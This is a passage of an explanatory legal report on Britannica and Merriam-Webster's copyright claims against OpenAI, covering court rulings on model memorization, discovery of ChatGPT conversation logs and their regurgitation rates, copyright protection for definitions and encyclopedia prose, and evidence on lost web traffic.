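The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's suit against the music generator Suno, though that judgment is not final either. The court again treated memorization in a model as reproduction and held the provider liable rather than the user, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail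 but still holds the work. The comparison answers the objection that a model's copy is inexact, but it is weaker on reliability, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time and a model may not.

The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges did not refer the OpenAI case to it and pointed to a pending Hungarian case, *Like Company v. Google*, to clarify the law. But on 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court that the Hungarian questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His advice is not binding, but if the judges follow it, they will rule on retrieval and leave the status of memorized text for another case.

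American law has not settled when a model contains a copy of a work. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the two US rulings of June 2025 on training with books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that US courts will look at what a model can do, and will probably find that it contains a copy of a particular work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

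Under that test, the publishers' prompts would be important evidence. A request that gives only an article's title is about as simple as extraction can be, so a long match in reply would favour Britannica. If the same request worked only once in a thousand attempts, OpenAI could argue that extracting the article was not straightforward. The test also applies to one work at a time, so extracting "Education" and "Tourism" would not establish that GPT-4 contains the rest of the encyclopedia.

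## What records of real ChatGPT conversations can show

Extraction tests don't show how often people write prompts that produce copied text. Suppose users ask for an encyclopedia entry in one of every 10,000 ChatGPT conversations, and one in 100 of those requests returns near-verbatim text. A tester who sends only such requests will find copying 1 percent of the time, but copied text will appear in only one conversation in a million. A random sample of real conversations estimates that lower rate directly, because it also includes conversations in which people asked for something else.

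The stay keeps Britannica and Merriam-Webster from demanding records of real ChatGPT conversations, but the news publishers and authors in the older cases obtained them after a long dispute about relevance and users' privacy.

### The orders for 20 million and 88 million conversations

*The New York Times* initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The news publishers later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, according to their July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024.

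OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only those conversations involving the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the OpenAI multidistrict litigation, rejected the offer and in November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with personal details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

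The publishers' own expert had predicted that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the sample would contain relevant material, so OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Judge Wang still found the logs relevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Conversations without copied text can bear on fair use because they show what people use ChatGPT for. They are also needed to calculate how often ChatGPT copies text, and without them the publishers could not check whether OpenAI's search had missed anything.

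OpenAI objected on privacy grounds that the conversations belonged to people outside the lawsuit. Judge Stein considered their privacy interest weaker than that of the people recorded in a wiretap case OpenAI had cited, because users give their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company keeps them in the normal course of business. The sample was also a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI retains, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and a strict confidentiality order covers the sample.

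Removing personal details from the logs also made them less useful. OpenAI's first version, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. The News Plaintiffs say the remaining redactions still hide some of their names and web addresses, which makes the logs harder to search.

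On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had already stripped of personal details for internal use. OpenAI had resisted handing them over, calling them "non-representative, incomplete sources of user data". If that is right, a copying rate measured from these logs may not apply to ChatGPT as a whole, despite the large sample.

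### What the searches found

The results became public in September 2026, when the parties asked for summary judgment. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives the figures for news articles, and a separate brief (OpenAI, 2026) gives those for books.

| Works searched for | Who searched | Conversations | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 1 in 830,000 |
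| 212 books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Books | The authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 1 in 3.5 million |

OpenAI adds that the news publishers' experts found rates from 0.000002 percent for The Intercept to 0.00011 percent for the *Times* and the Daily News group. The lowest rate must come from a larger set of logs, because 0.000002 percent of 20 million conversations is less than one conversation.

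Most of the matches were short. The two longest that OpenAI reports for news articles were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 book matches, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Most would fall below the minimum of about 37 words that researchers use for claiming memorization. For comparison, the authors' expert extracted a passage of 1,899 words from one of OpenAI's models, after more than 5.3 million prompts.

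OpenAI also says that no match with a book exceeded 0.017 percent of the book's text. That is hard to reconcile with the 122-word match, which would have to come from a book of more than 700,000 words. OpenAI may have meant 0.17 percent, which would fit a novel of about 72,000 words.

The news brief does not state how many consecutive words counted as a match, or whether the expert excluded text users had pasted into the chat. Either choice could change the count. A search for verbatim text also misses summaries, which are part of Britannica's complaint.

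The plaintiffs' account of the logs is mostly sealed. The brief from the authors suing as Class Plaintiffs (2026) has a section on copied material reaching users, but almost all of it is redacted. Most of the public figures therefore come from OpenAI, including those in its description of what the plaintiffs' experts found.

OpenAI concludes that regurgitation "hardly ever happens" and that people do not use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles. The News Plaintiffs reply that the sample is too distorted to support these conclusions. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, that motion was still pending when the summary judgment briefs were filed, and the publishers consider their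 claims about ChatGPT's output not ready for judgment until the court rules on it.

### What the counts mean

OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of copied text in a sample of 20 million conversations. Allowing for chance, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 15 to 36 cases, or one conversation in 1.3 million to one in 560,000. A rate of one in 100,000 would have produced about 200 cases, far above that range, provided that the sample is random and the search caught the matches.

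If a random sample of 20 million conversations contained no copying, one could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below about one in 6.7 million, but not that it was zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no case among *n* randomly chosen conversations is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*.

A very low rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models every week. If each had just one conversation a week, the rate of 24 in 20 million would produce about 1,200 matches a week, or more than 60,000 a year. Most would be a sentence or two long, and they would be spread over a very large number of articles.

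The rate is higher if the denominator includes only relevant conversations. The publishers' expert predicted that 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample would contain relevant material. If that was correct, the 24 matches would be between 2 and 12 percent of them. Most people who ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet would not have read a newspaper article instead, so the narrower rate is a better measure of what happens when people want news. But the expert made that prediction before seeing the logs, and the public filings don't give the actual number of relevant conversations.

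OpenAI's expert tried prompts about the publishers' work, which also leaves out unrelated uses of ChatGPT such as spreadsheets. He chose 710 of the news works at random and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. This is close to the test that would be most useful for Britannica, but its value depends on whether the prompts resembled readers' questions.

### Missing conversations

The sample leaves out temporary chats, chats that users deleted and business accounts, according to Anderson Kill, a law firm. Leaving out deleted chats could be a serious problem for a newspaper with a paywall. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the older cases, the court raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete those chats. It endorsed comparing deleted chats with retained ones, but the results are redacted in the News Plaintiffs' motion. The problem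 is probably smaller for Merriam-Webster, because its definitions are free to read and users have little reason to hide that they asked for one.

The News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the conversations chosen for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. That alone would probably not change the overall finding. If the two million replaced conversations had contained matches at ten times the rate of the others, the sample would have had about 46 matches instead of 24.

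The effect on retrieval is more important for Britannica. According to the News Plaintiffs, the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. Retrieval is the likelier source of the Hamilton-Burr list in Britannica's complaint and a possible source of the definition of "plagiarize". The sample also ends only a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024. ChatGPT could already browse the web in a more limited way, but if people now use it to search far more often, the logs may understate how much text it copies from retrieved pages.

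### The output filter

The filter is the last of several safeguards that OpenAI describes in its brief on the books, after deduplication and training the models to refuse. It checks answers as the model produces them. Comparing every answer with all the training data would be impractical, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that can quickly test whether a piece of text is on a list.

To add a sequence of words to the list, the software runs it through several mathematical functions, each of which marks one position in the table. To check a new sequence, it applies the same functions and looks at the resulting positions. If any position is unmarked, the sequence is not on the list. If all are marked, it almost certainly is, though other sequences may occasionally have marked the same positions. A basic Bloom filter detects every sequence on its list, but it does not stop text that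 OpenAI left off.

OpenAI filled the list with sequences that its internal tests had found the models more likely to regurgitate. The News Plaintiffs' heavily redacted account suggests that OpenAI paid particular attention to text from the *Times*. If so, a low regurgitation rate for *Times* articles would be a poor guide to the rate for publishers whose work OpenAI had not tested. No public evidence shows whether the list includes anything from Britannica or Merriam-Webster.

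The logs from before the filter should help separate what the models had memorized from what the filter blocked. The authors' 108 million conversations equal the 20 million and the 88 million combined, so their count of 31 matches probably includes those older logs. Surprisingly, that is a lower rate than the 14 matches OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million alone. This is only weak evidence that the filter made little difference, because the two sides may have defined a match differently, the older logs may not be representative, and people may have asked for different things in ChatGPT's first months. A fair comparison would apply one definition to both sets of logs and report the results for each separately.

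### Applying the results to Britannica

The experts searched these logs for news articles and books, and their results are hard to apply to an encyclopedia. They found 24 matches for 10.8 million news works but 14 for only 212 books. Nearly 100,000 works, the number in Britannica's complaint, would produce about 0.2 matches in 20 million conversations at the rate for news and about 6,600 at the rate for books. The gap probably reflects how often other texts quote famous novels. The rate for Britannica's articles could fall anywhere between the two.

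Dictionary definitions would need a different search. A rule that required 25 consecutive matching words would miss the twenty-word definition of "plagiarize". A lower threshold would catch it but also catch copies that came from other websites. The logs could help identify the source if they record which pages ChatGPT retrieved. They would also show whether the user asked for Merriam-Webster's definition by name.

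If the stay ends, Britannica and Merriam-Webster could ask to search the same 20 million conversations, so OpenAI would not have to prepare a new sample. But those conversations stop in November 2024, sixteen months before the publishers sued. The publishers would need newer logs to find out what ChatGPT was giving users in March 2026.

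## Which parts of a dictionary or encyclopedia copyright protects

A ChatGPT answer can give the same facts as a reference work without infringing its copyright. US copyright protects an author's original expression, but anyone may use the facts, ideas and methods in a work. Much of what people look up in a dictionary or an encyclopedia is fact, so the publishers have to show that ChatGPT's answers also contain protected expression.

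### Facts, merger and selection

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a telephone directory, a reference work with almost no expression in it. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published its subscribers' names, towns and numbers. Feist, which published directories for wider areas, copied more than 1,300 of Rural's listings without permission. Four were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying, according to the opinion's text on Open Casebook. Rural argued that Feist should have collected the information itself, door to door or by telephone, and the trial court ruled in Rural's favour.

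The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that copyright requires originality, which means the author created the material independently and with at least a little creativity. Rural had not invented its subscribers' phone numbers, and alphabetical order was too commonplace to count as creative. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had protected compilations as a reward for the work of compiling them.

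The planted entries proved that Feist had copied, and Rural still lost. Likewise, even if Britannica proved that ChatGPT took a date from one of its articles, it would have no copyright claim, however much its editors had spent checking the date. Britannica can own the way its writers present the facts. The Court wrote that others may copy the facts "but not the precise words used to present them".

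Courts refuse to protect even exact wording when people can express an idea in only one way, or only a few, because protecting the wording would give its author control of the idea. This is called the merger doctrine because the idea and its expression have merged. The law firm Paul, Weiss contrasts a murder mystery, which writers can tell in thousands of ways, with e=mc², which has practically only one form. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a sweepstakes rule, reasoning that a handful of copyrighted versions could use up all the practical ways of stating it.

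Copyright can also protect the selection and arrangement of facts or quotations, if the compiler chose creatively what to include or how to order it. The Court in *Feist* called this protection "thin", because a competitor may reuse the items as long as it makes its own choices. Samuelson (2016) explains that choices that follow from a system or from the compilation's function may get no protection. One appeals court, for example, denied protection to the selection of facts in a title company's report on a property because industry standards dictated what the report contained.

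### A one-line definition

OpenAI's best argument is merger, because the meaning of a word is a fact about how people use it, and a lexicographer who has to report that fact accurately in one line has few wordings to choose from. Merriam-Webster's first sense of "plagiarize" begins "to steal and pass off (the ideas or words of another) as one's own". Oxford's definition has "take" instead of "steal", but also contains "pass it off as one's own". The Copyright Office does not register short phrases such as names, titles and slogans, although a twenty-word definition is longer than most of those.

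Merriam-Webster can reply that the two definitions differ because someone chose "steal", which is a harsher word than "take". Lexicographers also decide how many senses a word has and where one sense ends and the next begins. If definitions merged with their meanings, dictionaries written independently would usually agree word for word, and they don't.

A 1997 decision supports that reply. In *American Dental Association v. Delta Dental Plans Association*, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that even the short descriptions in a numbered code of dental procedures were original, since the association could have worded them differently. The decision doesn't bind a judge in New York, and the defendant in that case had copied much of the code rather than just one entry.

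Older decisions on definitions and word lists point in different directions. In *Webb v. Powers* (1847), a case in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts, the defendants had copied definitions into a smaller, cheaper book that consisted mostly of original poetry. The judge held that copying the definitions did not infringe by itself, but might if the defendants had also copied a new feature of the earlier book's arrangement. The judge added that nobody would complain of a new dictionary that made an important addition to earlier ones, and gave Webster's many added words as an example. This reasoning fits modern law poorly because adding new material no longer excuses copying protected text, and *Feist* made the "new toil" that the judge credited irrelevant.

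*College Entrance Book Co. v. Amsco Book Co.* (1941) is more useful to Merriam-Webster because it comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose precedents bind Judge Stein. It concerned lists of French words, with their articles and English translations, in two competing study books. According to the opinion as Hall Approved reproduces it, the defendant's president admitted using the plaintiff's books to some extent but attributed the similarities to official syllabuses, dictionaries and a teacher's translations. The trial court accepted that explanation, but the Second Circuit reversed and found infringement. However, the case involved whole lists, and it was decided fifty years before *Feist*, when the labour of compiling could still count in a plaintiff's favour.

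The definition of "plagiarize" is therefore a weak basis for a copyright claim on its own. Merriam-Webster would have a stronger case if it could show that ChatGPT reproduces thousands of its definitions. Merger might excuse some of that copying, but it is unlikely that every one of those words can be defined in only a few ways. The dictionary's arrangement adds little to the claim, because the entries are in alphabetical order and the senses of each word are listed from oldest to newest. OpenAI could call that ordering of senses a method, which copyright does not protect. Usage notes are more likely to be protected, because a lexicographer has much more freedom in writing a paragraph of advice than in writing a definition.

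### A passage of encyclopedia prose

Suppose the encyclopedia entry on the lake from the earlier example contains this sentence: "The lake, a sliver of meltwater wedged between two granite ridges, last froze from shore to shore in 1911." Anyone may report that the lake lies between granite ridges and last froze over in 1911. But a writer who changed "sliver" to "strip" and kept the rest would be copying expression.

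Merger might cover a bare sentence such as "The lake last froze over in 1911", but it becomes less plausible as a passage gets longer. If each of 20 sentences had only three reasonable wordings, a writer could word the passage in about 3.5 billion ways, even without reordering the facts. The long near-verbatim passages that GPT-4 allegedly produced from "Education" and "Tourism" are thus the publishers' best examples of protected expression.

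OpenAI's best response is that copyright protects only some of the matching text in such a passage. Encyclopedias use plain, neutral prose full of names, dates and standard phrases, and they often tell a subject's history in chronological order. OpenAI could ask the court to disregard these features and compare only what remains. This might defeat a claim over scattered short matches, but it is less likely to work against a claim over several consecutive paragraphs, because the way the sentences connect and develop the subject is also the writer's expression.

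### A curated list of quotations

Britannica's claim to the Hamilton-Burr list depends only on selection and arrangement, and any quotations from letters and newspapers of the time are in the public domain.

The Second Circuit protected a similar compilation in *Lipton v. Nature Co.* (1995). James Lipton had collected old collective nouns for animals, such as "a pride of lions", and the court upheld a finding that a company had infringed by copying his selection and arrangement. Britannica can argue that choosing ten things readers "need to know" about a duel takes at least as much judgment as Lipton's selection did. It can also cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the dispute over Westlaw's short summaries of court opinions. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court in *Ross* stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI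 case.

OpenAI can argue that few good quotations about the duel survive, that any popular account would include the most famous ones, and that chronological order is as obvious as alphabetical order. The Second Circuit doubted a similar claim to creative selection in *Silverstein v. Penguin Putnam* (2004), in which the editor Stuart Silverstein had included every poem he could find that Dorothy Parker left out of her own collections.

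Britannica's list seems closer to Lipton's. Its editors chose ten quotations and trimmed them, and ChatGPT allegedly reproduced all those decisions. But the protection is thin, so ChatGPT probably would not have infringed if it had kept four of the quotations and chosen six others.

### How courts compare two texts

A copyright owner must prove both that the defendant copied the work and that the two texts are substantially similar in their protected expression. Judges in New York normally assess similarity with the ordinary observer test, which is whether an average person would overlook the differences and conclude that one text came from the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, they use a stricter "more discerning" version of the test and compare only the protected material.

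The Second Circuit applied these ideas to news summaries in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles. The court found that most of the abstracts infringed because they closely followed the articles' wording and structure, but it found no infringement where an abstract arranged and worded the facts differently. It contrasted copying about 20 percent of an article with copying well over half, but refused to turn those figures into a rule. In the earlier lake example, the near-verbatim passage was 40 percent of the text, which falls between the two, so a court would have to consider what the copied words contributed to the entry.

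### The 2025 rulings on summaries

Judge Stein first ruled on ChatGPT's summaries on 4 April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), which publishes *Mother Jones*, had sued over what it called "abridgments" of its articles, which were detailed summaries, usually in bullet points. This claim was separate from its claim about regurgitated text. Judge Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He held that they were not substantially similar as a matter of law, meaning that no reasonable jury could decide otherwise. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so CIR could not amend it.

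On 27 October 2025 Judge Stein reached the opposite result for books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two ChatGPT outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. Although the summary of *A Game of Thrones* left out many details, he concluded that a reasonable jury could find it substantially similar to the novel because it contained the setting, plot and characters. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that OpenAI compared these outputs with the CIR abridgments. Judge Stein answered in a footnote that the news abridgments had repeated only elements copyright does not protect, such as facts.

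The two rulings are consistent because Martin invented the events of the novel, so anyone who retells them in new words still takes something he created. CIR's reporters may have spent months establishing what happened in a real scandal, but under *Feist* that work does not make the events their property. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs in the October case also own rights in nonfiction. Judge Stein based the decision on Martin's novels, so it gives little guidance about summaries of a biography or a history book.

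On 13 November 2025 another judge in the same court, Colleen McMahon, allowed news publishers to pursue a claim over "substitutive summaries" against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025) appears to conflict with the CIR ruling, but the texts were different. The publishers had attached 75 examples, alleging that 50 contained verbatim copying and that the other 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. In response to the prompt "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Cohere's system allegedly copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes.

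Cohere relied on the 20 percent figure from *Nihon* to argue that some of its summaries copied too little to infringe. McMahon replied that the Second Circuit had rejected a simple word count, and she left the comparison to a jury. She didn't assess each example separately, so her decision does not establish that every paraphrase could infringe.

Judge Stein's opinion of 15 December 2025 in Ziff Davis's suit, part of *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, adds less here. Barry Sookman lists copyright infringement in AI output among the claims the ruling confirmed, but OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss that claim. The relevant part concerns copies from which OpenAI had allegedly removed copyright management information, such as the author's name or a copyright notice. OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained the outputs. Stein (2025)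 found their results enough to make it plausible that other users had received such copies too.

McMahon accepted similar evidence from the publishers' investigators in the Cohere case, noting that outsiders cannot see what an AI system gives its users. Both judges were deciding only whether the plaintiffs could proceed. McMahon distinguished an earlier case, *Matthew Bender v. West*, in which a company had finished discovery and still could not show infringement by anyone except its own lawyers. Britannica may therefore need evidence beyond its own prompts by summary judgment for the counts that depend on infringement by ChatGPT's users.

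### A ChatGPT summary of a Britannica article

If ChatGPT reduces Britannica's "Tourism" article to ten bullet points in new words, the closest precedent is the CIR ruling, which favours OpenAI. To rule for the publishers, Judge Stein would have to explain why his own decision in that case does not apply. Calling the summary an abridgment would not be enough, since CIR used the same word and lost.

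Britannica's best argument for a different result is that an encyclopedia article involves more selection than a news report. A contributor has to reduce the history of tourism to a few thousand words and decide which events matter and how they are related. If ChatGPT's summary followed those decisions point by point, it could copy the article's selection and arrangement without repeating its sentences. But a summary that kept only a tenth of the facts would involve a new selection. OpenAI could also argue that any short history of tourism has to cover much the same developments, and that a contributor's theory about them is an idea, which copyright does not protect.

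The publishers would have a stronger case with answers that resemble Cohere's. To find them, they could ask ChatGPT to summarize a few hundred articles with search switched on, since a model that has just received an article's text may borrow its phrasing. In each answer, they could mark the distinctive phrases and the sentences that follow the article's structure, leaving out names, dates and stock expressions. If an answer repeated whole paragraphs with only small changes, calling it a summary would not protect OpenAI.

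Experts told Law360 in *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* that news publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose and not merely their facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. This is awkward for Britannica, because the answers that keep the most readers away from its website could be summaries in new words, which may not infringe its copyright.

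None of the 2025 rulings decided whether an output was fair use. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that ChatGPT's book summaries are no different from the ones people can already read for free online. This argument is mainly about market harm. The existence of free summaries does not make ChatGPT's summary of a novel less similar to the novel, and those free summaries may themselves depend on fair use. OpenAI may not need a fair use defence for a summary of an encyclopedia article if the summary takes only facts.

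The judge in the Perplexity case could accept or reject the company's main defense of answers drawn from the same reference works without deciding how much of a definition or an encyclopedia article copyright protects. In November 2025, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the publishers' claim over its outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). It argued mainly that the user, not Perplexity, makes any copy, and that the publishers' examples reflected "atypical usage".

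## What traffic data show about diversion

The publishers also allege that ChatGPT diverts people who would otherwise visit their websites, The Washington Times reported. None of the press accounts of the complaint gives a figure for lost visits, clicks or revenue.

In the complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, Britannica and Merriam-Webster accuse ChatGPT of "cannibalizing traffic to defendants' websites". The word "defendants'" must be a slip, since the defendant is OpenAI. The matching sentence in the complaint against Perplexity has "Plaintiffs' websites".

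The phrase "would otherwise visit" makes the claim difficult to assess because it requires comparing the websites' actual traffic with the traffic they would have had without ChatGPT. Traffic counts provide only the first figure, since nobody can observe the second.

### Traffic to the two websites

When the publishers sued Perplexity, Britannica reported over one billion sessions at britannica.com in 2024 and another 1.4 billion at its other websites, including merriam-webster.com. A session is one visit, during which a reader may open several pages. The company also reported more than seven billion page views a year.

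These session totals cover a single year, so they can't show whether traffic rose or fell. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a before-and-after comparison would need figures from 2022 or earlier, counted the same way.

Outsiders have to rely on estimates. Similarweb (2025), a firm that estimates web traffic from samples of browsing and other data, ranked britannica.com 1,751st in the world in December 2025. It estimated that the average visit covered 2.63 pages and lasted 2 minutes 19 seconds, compared with 2.73 pages and just under three minutes for merriam-webster.com. If Britannica's other websites resemble Merriam-Webster's, the 2024 sessions would produce about 6.5 billion page views at those rates. That is close to the company's own figure, so the estimates of pages per visit look reasonable.

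A site's rank is a poor measure of lost readers because it can fall when other sites grow. The bounce rate, the share of visits that end after one page, is more informative. Similarweb put it at 61 percent for britannica.com and 55 percent for merriam-webster.com. Many of those visitors probably wanted one fact or one definition, which ChatGPT can easily supply, but so can Google.

Similarweb labels its britannica.com figures as estimates and invites the owner to verify them by connecting Google Analytics, which counts visits on the site itself. Jansen, Jung and Salminen (2022) compared the two services on 86 websites and found that Similarweb's visit totals were about a fifth lower on average. An undercount would distort a percentage change only if the undercounted share varied over time. For example, if a site has 100 million visits in each of two years, but Similarweb detects 80 percent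 of them in the first year and 72 percent in the second, it will report a 10 percent fall.

The public figures therefore do not establish that either website has lost traffic since ChatGPT's release. There is better evidence for Wikipedia, which Similarweb listed as britannica.com's top competitor in May 2026.

### Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT

DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) reports, using Similarweb's estimates, that Wikipedia's average daily visits fell 23 percent, from more than 165 million in March 2022 to under 128 million in March 2025. ChatGPT was released eight months after the first of those dates, so some of the fall may have come before it. The comparison also doesn't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes over the three years.

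The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, can count page views directly but has trouble telling people from bots. In May 2025 it noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil. After improving its bot detection and reclassifying the data for March to August, it found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views in recent months were down roughly 8 percent from the same months of 2024. It attributed the decline to generative AI and social media, and mentioned search engines that answer questions directly.

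Bots had hidden part of this decline. A new filter can also exaggerate a decline if the earlier figures include bot visits that it would have removed. Britannica and Merriam-Webster would face the same problem with their records, especially since they accuse AI companies of sending bots to their websites.

Other researchers have compared groups that ChatGPT should affect differently. Reeves, Yin and Simperl, in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), studied 12 language editions of Wikipedia. Page views rose after ChatGPT's launch, but they rose less in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it was not. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown no harm. The difference between languages suggests that ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth, although the two groups could have differed for other reasons.

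*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Lyu and colleagues, compares Wikipedia articles that resemble what ChatGPT 3.5 would write on the same subject with articles that do not. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views after ChatGPT's launch than the dissimilar ones did. This comparison removes any influence that affects all articles equally, such as a general fall in Wikipedia's search ranking. The result is relevant to Britannica because general survey articles are easy for a chatbot to imitate. But if the dissimilar articles also lost readers to ChatGPT, the total loss would be larger than the measured difference.

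### Homework help and programming questions

The largest reported losses are at websites people visit for a specific answer. *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by the firm OneLittleWeb of 9,531 online tools through April 2026. Visits to Chegg, which sells homework help, fell 61 percent. Visits fell 29 percent at the study-card site Quizlet and 22.5 percent overall at translation tools.

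Substitution is a natural explanation, since students who once paid Chegg for a worked answer can get one from ChatGPT. But these figures are website totals and do not track individual students. Chegg itself sued Google in February 2025, alleging that Google's AI summaries were taking its traffic.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) made a more careful estimate for programming by studying Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese websites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to those sites.

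The study is good evidence that a chatbot can replace a website quickly. It doesn't give a percentage for Britannica's lost traffic, because it counted posts and most visitors to a reference website only read. Programmers also adopted ChatGPT early, and it could write code for their particular problem. A dictionary reader who wants the meaning of one word gains less by switching.

### Clicks when Google gives the answer

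Google now does much of what the publishers accuse ChatGPT of doing. It often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. The Pew Research Center studied the effect of these summaries by recording the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to take part. They made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, about 18 percent of which produced an AI summary.

| What users did | With an AI summary | Without one |
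|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

Pew observed real behaviour, which is an advantage over asking people what they remember. But Google chose which searches received a summary, and it showed summaries more often for full questions and long searches. People who type a question may click less anyway because they want a quick answer, so the summaries may have caused only part of the gap between the 15 and 8 percent click rates. Google called the study's methodology flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative.

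A more recent estimate, from 2026, is much smaller. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington paper found AI Overviews reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. Google disputes that measure too. The two results are compatible because Pew looked at individual searches that had a summary, and most searches in its study had none. Search referrals are also only part of a site's traffic. If they made up 70 percent of visits, a 5 percent cut would reduce total visits by 3.5 percent.

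This research makes the publishers' theory more plausible, because people do seem to click links less often when they are given a complete answer. But it also lets OpenAI blame another company for any fall in the publishers' traffic.

### Visits that chatbots send back

To find ChatGPT's net effect, the publishers would have to subtract the visits it sends them through links from the ones it takes away.

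So far, ChatGPT appears to send few visitors to news websites. Similarweb estimated in 2025 that it sent them about 25 million visits from January to May of that year, up from fewer than one million in the same months of 2024. Over roughly the same period, visits to news sites from search engines fell from more than 2.3 billion a month to under 1.7 billion. ChatGPT was therefore sending about 5 million visits a month, while monthly visits from search had fallen by about 600 million.

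Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, compares how many pages a company's bots fetch from those sites with how many visitors the company sends to them. In June 2025 it reported 1,700 fetches per visitor for OpenAI and 14 for Google. Some of OpenAI's bots collect training data and don't show users links, so the ratio is not a click rate. It also misses some visits from ChatGPT's mobile app, because visits from apps often carry no record of where they came from.

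Neither figure is specific to reference works, whose readers may follow links less often than people who want the rest of a news story.

### Questions that would never have led to a visit

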